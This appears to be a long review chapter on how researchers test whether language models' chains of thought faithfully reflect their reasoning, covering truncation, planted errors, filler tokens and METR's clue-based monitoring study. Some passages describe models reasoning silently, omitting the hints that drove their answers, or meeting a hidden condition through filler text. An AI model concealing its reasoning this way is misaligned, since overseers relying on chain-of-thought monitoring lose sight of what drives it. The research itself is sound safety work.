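Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science, logic problems and the algebra problems in AQuA. In one AQuA question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. It wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2% and chose option D.

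The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, with some randomness so that they differed. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and also tried removing all of it. Each time, they asked the model for its answer again and recorded whether it matched the answer given after the full chain.

They summarised the results as the *area over the curve*. The curve plots how often the answers match against how much of the chain the model received, and the score is the area above it:

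area over the curve = 1 − average same-answer rate across the whole chain

Suppose a model's answer matches the one it gives after its full chain of thought 40% of the time with no reasoning, 50% with a quarter of the chain, 70% with half, 90% with three quarters and 100% with all of it. If straight lines join these points, the average match rates over the four quarters are 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%. Their mean is 70%, so the score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A score of 0 would mean that the model always gave the same answer, however much of the chain it had. The score cannot reach 1, because the answers always match at the end and sometimes match earlier by luck.

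| Task | Truncation score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 |

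With its full reasoning, the model gave a different answer than it did with none in over 60% of AQuA cases, but in under 10% of cases on the school science tasks, OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. On AQuA, the model rarely reached its final answer before the last two sentences of its reasoning.

### Planting a mistake

For the corruption test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the chain to introduce an error. The researchers deleted everything after that sentence, and the assistant continued the reasoning from there before answering. In the Huhulian problem, the altered sentence gave the share of owners with four televisions as 20% instead of 24%. The assistant then calculated 20% of 30%, which is 6%. None of the options was 6%, so it chose 4.67%.

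Lanham and colleagues present this as the model choosing the option closest to its result, but the original answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%. The planted error clearly affected the calculation, but the final choice doesn't follow from the text. The test still counts the changed answer as a sign that the model used its reasoning.

Corruption scores were higher than truncation scores on every task, as one would expect, because a mistake pushes the model towards a different answer, whereas after a cut it can still work out the rest without writing it out. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar difference in reasoning models. Removing the last part of a chain disrupted answers less than inserting a wrong final value, which the models often copied. This copying shows that a model relies on its text, but perhaps only on the last line.

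### How the tests differ from erasure

Both tests resemble the erasure tests of 2020, but they alter the model's own reasoning instead of the input. This difference affects nearly every part of their design.

| | Erasure | Truncation | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter alters | words in the input | the end of the model's reasoning | one sentence of the model's reasoning |
| What the model still has | the rest of the input | the question and the earlier reasoning | the question, the earlier reasoning and the error |
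| What counts as an effect | a drop in the probability of the predicted class | a different final answer | a different final answer |
| Point of comparison | removing randomly ranked words | the answer after the full chain | the answer after the original chain |
| What is unnatural | text with words missing | reasoning that stops early | an error the model did not write |

The effect of a deletion depends mainly on what the experimenter removes. A model that reads a beer review without the word "gross" can recover the drinker's opinion only if other words reveal it. But if the experimenter removes "0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%" from a chain of thought, the model can redo the calculation, because both numbers are in the question. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the model could answer without the text, not that it ignored the text when it was there.

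Counting changed answers is also cruder than measuring probabilities. If a model's confidence in option D falls from 95% to 55%, the answer stays the same and the truncation test records no effect. *LIFT* (2025) measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls when a step and everything after it are removed, which is close to ERASER's earlier comprehensiveness score.

The lack of a baseline for corruption tests is a more serious problem. DeYoung and colleagues could compare an explanation's score with the score for random words. A corruption test needs a similar comparison, such as rewriting the chain from the same point without an error. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer by chance when it writes its reasoning again may appear faithful. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language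 Models?*, when they planted mistakes under five prompting methods. One method, in which the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own work, scored well on the test but performed poorly on the tasks. They attribute its test score to a greater tendency to change its output.

Truncation can also create unnatural inputs, though the problem is milder than with erasure. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) suggests that truncation may produce incomplete or nonsensical sentences unlike the model's training data. Lanham and colleagues avoided broken sentences by cutting only between them, but the model still had to answer from an unfinished argument. *LIFT* prefers truncation to editing because editing can introduce strange or inconsistent steps. Both concerns are reasonable, but the first applies to truncation and the second to editing.

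Later papers also use the name "early answering" for different procedures. *CASE* (2026) cuts the chain at every sentence boundary, as the original test did, whereas *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) removes one third of the chain. If a model's answer stops changing halfway through the chain, its reasoning would look post-hoc on the second test and less so on the first, so scores from the two tests are not interchangeable.

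### When the model repairs the error

A language model given a damaged chain of thought can continue writing and may detect the damage, whereas a classifier given a review with missing words can only return a label. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, changed a number, deleted everything after it and had the model finish. They checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model followed it, so a right answer meant that the model had recovered from the error.

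They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or gave the correct value immediately after the wrong one, and unfaithful if the right answer appeared with nothing in the text to account for it. The table shows their results on GSM8K for errors that added 1 to a number and errors that added 101.

| Model | Error | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
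| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | +1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | +101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus kept the right answer at fairly similar rates, but GPT-4 usually corrected the mistake explicitly, while Claude usually recovered without mentioning it. A corruption test would count every recovery as a failure to use the reasoning. For GPT-4 that would often be wrong, because a model has to read a mistake to correct it. Claude's silent recoveries are better evidence that the answer did not come from the text.

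In one solution, GPT-4 followed an inserted error and then corrected only part of it. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's total from $125 to $123 in both places where it appeared. GPT-4 used the wrong figure to calculate Daisy's share as $173, then added $100, $125 and $173 to get $398. It had restored Samantha's $125 without comment but left Daisy's share wrong. The correct answer is $400. A corruption test records only that the answer changed, so it misses the partial correction.

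Models recover less often from an error that is repeated. GPT-4 recovered from 78.6% of calculation errors on GSM8K when the wrong number appeared once, but from 26.5% when it appeared twice. Models recover more often when the text looks careless. Replacing ten characters at random in the text before the error raised Claude's recovery rate on another arithmetic dataset from 69.2% to 100%, and Claude almost always recovered without mentioning the error.

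Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce faithful and unfaithful recoveries, because the same change in the experiment affects them differently. The behaviour does differ, but the direction depends on the model. Larger errors made silent recoveries rarer in GPT-4 and more common in the other two models. This is weak evidence for a general account of two mechanisms, especially since nobody examined the models' internals.

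Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, made recovery part of the test. They altered one step in each of 7,691 correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. A language model then classified 21,238 continuations into three types of outcome.

| Questions | Right answer, error passed over in silence | Right answer, error corrected openly | Wrong answer |
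|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The distinction between silent and open recovery is unreliable. The share of recoveries counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that judged them. The rate of wrong answers is more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In a random sample from that dataset, two human readers attributed 24% of the continuations to the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The ranking of the three datasets stayed the same.

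Jia and Mu interpret the pattern as an effect of difficulty, with the model following its text more closely as questions approach the limit of its ability. In their best comparison, which uses the same kind of error throughout, altered numbers produced wrong answers 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers slightly more often than Gemma on GSM8K (5.1%), but much less often on MMLU (2.7%) and BIG-Bench Hard (16.8%).

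Oddly, a model with 9 billion parameters recovered from 96% of errors on GSM8K, while Llama-3 70B recovered from only 32% of the smaller errors. The choice of errors may partly explain the difference. Yee and colleagues kept only errors that mattered to the answer, while Jia and Mu altered steps at fixed points in the chain, and some of those changes may have been harmless.

Jia and Mu also argue that their method prevents the model from working out the answer from scratch, as it can when the experimenter asks for the answer in a separate turn. This claim is too strong, because the question is still in the context when the model continues its own text, and the silent recoveries on GSM8K suggest that the model uses it.

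### Relying on a text and being described by it

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object to calling any of these experiments tests of faithfulness. In their example, a model is asked what 3! equals. The reasoning says that 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 8, but the model answers 6, which is correct. The corruption test marks the model as unfaithful because it ignored the mistake. However, the test can't distinguish a model that disregards its reasoning from one that gives more weight to the question.

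They also argue more broadly that changing a text and observing the answer shows only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. Faithfulness concerns the process that produced those outputs, which the experiment doesn't examine. They regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

A comparison of the tests used the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The truncation and corruption tests often disagreed. On ComVE, which asks which of two statements makes sense, 69% of the chains from the chat version of Llama 2 7B counted as faithful under the truncation test, but only 29% did under the corruption test. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, didn't respond to the edits, so it scored 0% on both tests for e-SNLI and 100% on the paraphrasing test, where a model scores by keeping its answer.

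These results make it hard to treat a single score as a measure of faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues intended each of their tests only to rule out one way in which a chain could be unfaithful. Jia and Mu are more explicit, and claim to measure only whether the text influences the answer, not whether it describes the computation.

A model can rely on a chain of thought that leaves out the reason for its answer, as in a biased-context experiment. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to write an argument for option B that never mentions the professor, and the model then takes its answer from the argument. Cutting the argument short would often change the answer, so the chain would score well for reliance, but it would still omit the hint that led the model to argue for B. Reliance is the right thing to measure for finding out whether editing a chain will change what a model does, but it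 isn't enough to explain why the model chose B.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They concede that it too measures consistency, although it is closer to the model's internal workings.

### Steps that look unused

Duplicated steps cause the same problem as "great" and "love" in the film review, because deleting only one of them may change nothing. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that a model that reaches its answer by several routes would appear to use none of them. In its experiments, removing a step from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks, while removing one from Grok-4's almost never did. This is strong evidence that o4-mini used those steps, but Grok-4 could have either ignored its reasoning or had more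 of it than it needed.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to separate these explanations by testing each step twice. They make small changes to the numbers in the step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer moves, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. The *True-Thinking Score* averages the two effects, ignoring their signs:

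score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose the Huhulian solution ends with a check, "0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072". If the earlier working is intact, altering the check lowers the model's confidence in 7.2% only from 0.95 to 0.94, an effect of 0.01. If the earlier working is altered, confidence is 0.70 with a correct check and 0.20 with an incorrect one, an effect of 0.50. The score is the average of the two effects, ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. A test that only removed the check would not have detected its influence.

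Many steps still had almost no effect, and Zhao and colleagues call these "decorative". On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. The 0.005 cut-off is a choice, but a separate experiment supports ranking steps by score. Deleting the lower-scoring half preserved most of Nemotron's accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

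Zhao and colleagues also found that later steps tend to matter more. This seems to contradict Jia and Mu, whose planted errors led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time when they came early and 22.5% when they came late. The experimental designs probably explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues ask for an answer immediately after the step they are testing, so when that step is late, the chain is already close to a complete solution. Jia and Mu let the model continue, which gives an early error more time to spread. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks for a point in the chain where a step's influence peaks, and these results suggest that the position of any such peak will depend partly on when the experimenter asks for an answer.

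Reasoning models write much longer chains than the assistant of 2023, so they offer more to remove. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took 1,880 correct chains from four reasoning models and looked for the shortest opening after which the model, forced to stop thinking, gave the right answer. If that opening has k of the chain's N steps, then:

redundancy = 1 − k/N

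If the first four steps of a 20-step chain are enough, the chain's redundancy is 1 − 4/20 = 80%. Average redundancy on two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the chains. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, falling for the smallest model from 73% on the easiest MATH problems to 46% on the hardest.

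The shortest opening Zhai and colleagues tested was one step, so we can't tell from these figures which problems needed the first step and which needed no reasoning at all. They also had GPT-4o mini answer from the same openings. For Qwen3-30B on the MATH problems, redundancy was 91% when Qwen3 answered and 31% when GPT-4o mini did. They suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style of reasoning. It may also just be better at mathematics, in which case the opening did not contain the answer and Qwen3 worked out the rest without writing it down.

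Zhai and colleagues point out that a "redundant" step, one the model no longer needs to reach the right answer, may still have served a purpose. The experiment shows what the model can do when its chain of thought is cut short. In an uninterrupted run, the model might still use the later steps, for instance to check for mistakes, even if this particular chain contained none.

### Does the answer depend on the reasons it cites?

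A chain can influence an answer through steps that have no logical bearing on it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, therefore compare two patterns of dependence. A language model first maps which earlier steps support each later step and the answer. The researchers then measure how the tested model's predictions change when it has the whole of the preceding text, only the supporting steps, or only the question. This divides its dependence on earlier reasoning into a part that the stated support explains and a part beyond it:

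unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the support / total dependence

If the supporting steps account for 1.9 units of dependence and the rest of the text adds 0.1, unfaithfulness is 0.1/2.0 = 5%. A second score, inefficiency, is the share of dependence that comes from steps on paths that never reach the answer. A model can have low unfaithfulness and high inefficiency if it faithfully follows steps that don't lead to the answer.

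To check the scores, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B information and told it not to mention having received it. In one condition, they told the model that an expert endorsed its original answer. In another, they gave it an outline of the solution.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary prompt | Hidden answer | Hidden outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | unfaithfulness of the answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
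| MATH | unfaithfulness of the whole chain | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | unfaithfulness of the answer | 5.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | unfaithfulness of the whole chain | 26.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |

The hidden answer raised the score for the answer, and the hidden outline raised the score for the chain as a whole, most clearly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts. Inefficiency also changed as intended. On MATH, it was 36% with the ordinary prompt, 18% when the prompt asked the model to avoid redundant reasoning, and 49% when the prompt asked for more detail on the irrelevant steps.

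These are averages over many questions, and the shifts on MATH are only a point or two, which is too little to identify an individual chain that conceals something. The score also detects the hidden answer only indirectly. It splits the model's dependence on earlier steps into two parts, and neither includes the direct influence of the expert's endorsement, which is in the prompt. The score may rise simply because the model depends less on the supporting steps once it has the answer. Dependence on steps outside the support isn't always suspicious either, since a model may look back at an unrelated step to keep its notation consistent.

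Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right. The method also relies on a language model to decide which steps support which, and Liu and colleagues call for more direct tests of faithfulness. Still, the comparison estimates how much of an answer's dependence on the preceding text runs through the reasons the text gives, whereas truncation can show only that the answer depends on the text.

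## Is reasoning that raises accuracy more faithful?

Tracing how an answer depends on each reasoning step takes a lot of work. A simpler sign that a model uses its reasoning is that it gets more questions right when it reasons first. If the text raises accuracy, it must have affected some answers, so it seems a better guide to how the model reached its answers than text that had no effect.

The argument starts with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model answers the same questions with and without writing out its reasoning:

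gain in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

A gain in accuracy sets a minimum for how often the reasoning affected the answer. If accuracy rises by 15 points, the reasoning changed at least 15% of the answers from wrong to right. The total share it changed may be much higher, because it can also turn right answers wrong. If it corrects 20% of the answers and spoils another 20%, accuracy stays the same.

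A gain in accuracy is good evidence that a model used the text, meaning that its answers would have been different without it. Showing that the model used what the text says takes further experiments, because the extra computation that any text of that length allows could also explain the gain. A gain is almost no evidence that the text describes the whole process, because a model can use a text and its content even when the text leaves out something important. For example, the argument for option B never mentioned the professor's hint that prompted it.

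### An early gain that did not last

Before 2022, generating an explanation before answering rarely raised accuracy, and on e-SNLI it lowered it. The main exception was the CoS-E pipeline that Rajani and colleagues built in 2019, in which one language model, GPT, wrote the explanations and another, BERT, chose the answers. On the development questions, which researchers use to compare versions of a system, accuracy rose from 63.8% for BERT alone to 72.6%. BERT reached only 65.5% when it saw human explanations in training but none when it answered, so most of the gain seems to have come from reading the generated explanations.

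Rajani and colleagues also had some evidence that the content of the explanations mattered. For 50 questions, they replaced the explanations with misleading ones. For a question about what buying products can lead to if a couple has financial issues, the new explanation was "buying more will alleviate stress". The model's accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, well below the 50% it achieved with no explanation. The sample was small, but a model that ignored the content would not have lost half of its correct answers. The experiment was in effect a corruption test, four years before Lanham and colleagues introduced theirs.

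People found the generated explanations much less useful. When crowd workers saw an explanation and the three answer options but not the question, they picked the model's answer 42% of the time, compared with about 33% by guessing. With human explanations, the figure was only 52%. This doesn't show that the model ignored the explanations, because the model could read the question and the workers couldn't. For a question about what people could do that involves talking, the generated explanation was "people talk to each other". Without the question, this hardly helps anyone choose between "confession", "carnival" and "state park".

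Another figure is harder to reconcile with the idea that BERT followed the explanations. The explanations named at least one of the options 43% of the time, but only about a fifth of those named the option BERT chose. Rajani and colleagues took this as a sign that the explanations did more than point to the answer. It also means that BERT often chose an option the explanation hadn't named, even when the explanation named another.

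The gain disappeared on the harder, five-option version of the questions, where BERT scored 56.7% alone and 55.7% with generated explanations. In one case, BERT failed to choose "dresser drawers" even when given the explanation that a dresser drawer is the only place to store linens. Adding explanations also lowered accuracy slightly on two other commonsense datasets.

In 2020, Hase and colleagues rebuilt this system and three others with T5, a stronger model. None of the four differed significantly in accuracy from a T5 model without explanations. The largest changes were losses of 0.47 points on SNLI and 2.10 on CommonsenseQA. The CommonsenseQA result has a p-value of 0.33, which implies a margin of error of about four points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a small gain, but not one of nearly nine points. The results may differ because GPT's explanations gave BERT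 access to what a second model had learned. When T5 both explains and answers, its explanations may add little that it couldn't already use.

### Eight tasks and one outlier

Chain-of-thought prompting produced large gains in accuracy. PaLM, for example, gained 39 points on GSM8K, which means that at least 39% of its answers changed. The gains depended on scale. Lanham and colleagues found that models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing on the eight tasks studied.

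They also checked whether their 175-billion-parameter model relied more on its reasoning where reasoning raised accuracy more. The truncation score in the table measures how often the answer changes when the reasoning is cut short, so a higher score means more reliance.

| Task | Truncation score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | 15.32 |
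| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | 1.02 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | 3.77 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | 4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | 2.71 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | 2.28 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | 0.77 |

Lanham and colleagues were surprised to find "little correlation" between the score and the gain. But the ordinary correlation coefficient for these eight pairs is 0.72, which would normally count as strong on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

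Nearly all of the correlation comes from AQuA, which has by far the largest gain and the highest truncation score. Without AQuA, the correlation is −0.10. Leaving out HellaSwag instead raises it to 0.81. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the tasks and so limits the influence of an extreme value, is about 0.35. The corruption scores follow the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.69 across all eight tasks and −0.18 without AQuA.

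Eight points are too few to show whether accuracy gains and reliance on the reasoning are related in general. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.72 from eight points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.94. For the seven points without AQuA, the range is about −0.79 to 0.71. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample without extreme outliers. The data show only that one algebra task combined a large gain with heavy reliance.

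Lanham and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought may be faithful even when it doesn't improve performance. Individual tasks support this better than the overall pattern does. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task had the second-highest truncation score. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the model relied on it as much as it did on MMLU. The reasoning must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected on LogiQA, and more on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag result makes their conclusion plausible, since a model that reasons badly and follows its reasoning will get more answers wrong.

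### Models rely on the text when they need it

A rival explanation, that reliance depends on whether the model could have answered without the written reasoning, fits the same eight tasks much better. The model's answers tended to depend more on its reasoning in tasks where it did worse by answering directly. The correlation between the truncation score and accuracy *without* reasoning is −0.94, compared with −0.95 when AQuA is excluded and −0.92 using ranks.

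Part of this is unavoidable, because reasoning can change few answers on a task the model already does well without it, however much the model relies on the reasoning. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so its answers could differ on at most 8% of questions.

Lanham and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by comparing models of different sizes. They measured how often each model's answer with reasoning differed from its answer without it. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six of them, it did so more often than models of any other size, including smaller ones, which Lanham and colleagues suspect could not yet use a chain of thought.

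They then varied the difficulty of a single kind of task, adding 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. 264 + 964 is easy to do in one step, while 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34 is much easier with intermediate totals. For a given model, harder sums made the answer more likely to change, and for a given sum, larger models changed their answers less. These questions had no answer options, so a model that gets a long sum wrong when it answers directly will almost certainly give a different number after working it out. On this task, the measure of reliance is therefore close to a measure of how often the model fails without reasoning.

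*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the size experiment with three families of open models. In Llama 2, reliance on the reasoning fell as the models grew, as in the original study. In the Pythia family, it rose until about 1 billion parameters and then fell. But the Pythia models did not reliably beat guessing, and many of them picked certain answer letters more often than others. A model that nearly always picks (A) will give the same answer with and without reasoning.

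To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model chose the same letter anyway:

corrected score = same answer with and without reasoning / same letter after shuffling

A higher score is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning. Accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the score before the correction and 74% after it. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is a poor test of faithfulness, since it would imply that models become less faithful simply by becoming more accurate.

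Some of this relationship is built into the formula. A model that always picks (A) scores 1/1 = 1. A model that answers every four-option question correctly also never changes its answer. But after shuffling, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so this model scores 1/0.25 = 4. An accurate model therefore gets a high score partly because its choices depend on the content of the options. The broader objection still holds without the correction, because post-hoc reasoning can be accurate and this measure can't distinguish accurate post-hoc reasoning from invented reasons.

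Bentham and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 on addition problems and found that the 13-billion-parameter model relied most on its reasoning for both two-digit and three-digit sums. If models rely on their reasoning more when they need it more, the size that relies on it most should be smaller for two-digit sums. However, three sizes are too few to detect a modest shift.

### Dots in place of reasons

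A gain in accuracy might also come from having more text, whatever it contains. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing each chain of thought with dots, varying the length from zero to that of the longest chain the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. For this model, extra computation alone could not explain the gains.

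That result held for other models of the time. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned that larger models might behave differently.

Some later models do benefit from filler, such as dots or counting. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, without allowing them any written reasoning. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72%. On small systems of equations, it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller, from 21% to 24%, when DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them.

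The dots carry no information about the question, so Brauer and colleagues looked for the computation in the model's activations. When the task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, they could read the first number from the activations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still present in the activations but the sum was missing.

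They also copied the model's stored values at the dots from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model used what it had computed at the dots.

Extra computation doesn't fully explain why filler text can raise accuracy, however. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with fillers such as animal names, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points, but the gains varied with the model, the task and the filler. Every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables in computer code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. On multiplication, the fillers that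 hurt accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had ten.

In one multiplication experiment, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from receiving any information from the question. The filler still raised accuracy, so the improvement can't have come from the model working on the question at those positions. They suggest that the filler may instead have shifted the model's attention or changed the position of the answer.

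Model size doesn't neatly predict which models benefit from filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, two of the benchmarks on which Lanham and colleagues had found no gain with much larger models. But it tried six kinds of filler in varying amounts, so the largest gain probably overstates the typical one.

These results limit what a gain in accuracy can show about content. If dots can raise accuracy, then the fact that a chain of thought raises it doesn't prove that the model used what the chain states. A fairer test compares the chain with filler:

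gain from reasoning = (accuracy with filler − accuracy with nothing) + (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy with filler)

Suppose a model scores 30% when it answers directly, 36% with filler and 80% with reasoning. Of the 50-point gain, 6 points could have come from text of any kind, and the other 44 needed something in the reasoning. In practice the part that needs the reasoning is often large, and Baherwani and colleagues note that filler cannot match an ordinary chain of thought. The 2023 test was a sound control for one model, but later researchers need to repeat it on their own models.

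Results with filler also weaken the case that a useful chain of thought is a complete record of the model's reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to do a calculation while also satisfying a hidden arithmetic condition. With filler, it met the condition without losing accuracy on the main task. In principle, the sentences in a chain of thought could also contribute to the answer while the model works on something else at the same token positions.

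### When the model cannot do without writing

If a model relies more on written reasoning when it needs it more, the best place to look for informative reasoning is a task that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took this approach in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025). Tamera Lanham, who had led the 2023 study, co-wrote it.

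METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. If a model answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. Earlier experiments of this kind used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 such questions without clues, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. METR therefore used problems whose answers were whole numbers and kept only those that a model had failed all ten times it tried.

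Some of the 131 clues had a professor state the answer, while others were small puzzles. In one puzzle, two colleagues discuss by email how long a donkey's piece of pasta was before the donkey bit it, and one remarks that adding 4 to the solution gives the target answer. The solution is 3 + 8 = 11 inches, so the clue points to 15. METR counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model, given the clue alone and asked to answer immediately, was right at most 1% of the time. It also dropped any clue that the model solved less than 95% of the time with reasoning. The remaining clues are an extreme case of reasoning that raises accuracy, with a gain of at least 94 percentage points.

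Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem. This result is the best evidence for the argument from accuracy. When Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B needed text to decipher a clue, they nearly always wrote out the steps in words a reader could follow.

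But METR counted a chain as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed the steps for working it out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model says it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, the chain passes because it shows the steps, even though it would mislead a reader about why the model did that calculation. Needing the text to work out difficult clues made models write down their calculations, but even then they were not reliably faithful under a stricter definition that required the chain to mention the clue.

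METR argues that the looser standard is often enough for monitoring. It gave another model, o3, the problem and the chain of thought but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on clues that were easy enough for the models to use without writing out any reasoning, even though the chains of thought often didn't acknowledge those clues. An incomplete chain of thought can evidently still reveal that the model used a clue, perhaps because it looks suspicious when the chain ends with the right answer to a hard problem without ever solving it.

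The test was easier than real monitoring would be. The runs without clues used problems the models could sometimes solve, so o3 may have been recognising successful mathematics as much as the absence of a clue. The models also usually ignored clues unless METR firmly told them to use them, and this may have made them discuss the clues more openly. METR acknowledges both problems and does not claim that the results apply to real misconduct.

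The set of tasks that require written reasoning also changes from model to model. METR tested its models on immediate answers without filler, but DeepSeek V3's gains from dots suggest that such answers can underestimate what a model can do without written reasoning. A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, to write its own filler and no reasoning. It complied in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting.

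## Can a model be led to explain itself inconsistently?

Experiments that cut, corrupt or replace a chain of thought only work if the model reasons before it answers. Another kind of test also works when the model answers first. The experimenter asks the model two related questions and compares its explanations, which should not contradict each other.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, automated the search for such contradictions. They attacked the explain-then-predict system from e-SNLI, in which one network writes an explanation and another uses it to predict the label.

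### Working backwards from a contradiction

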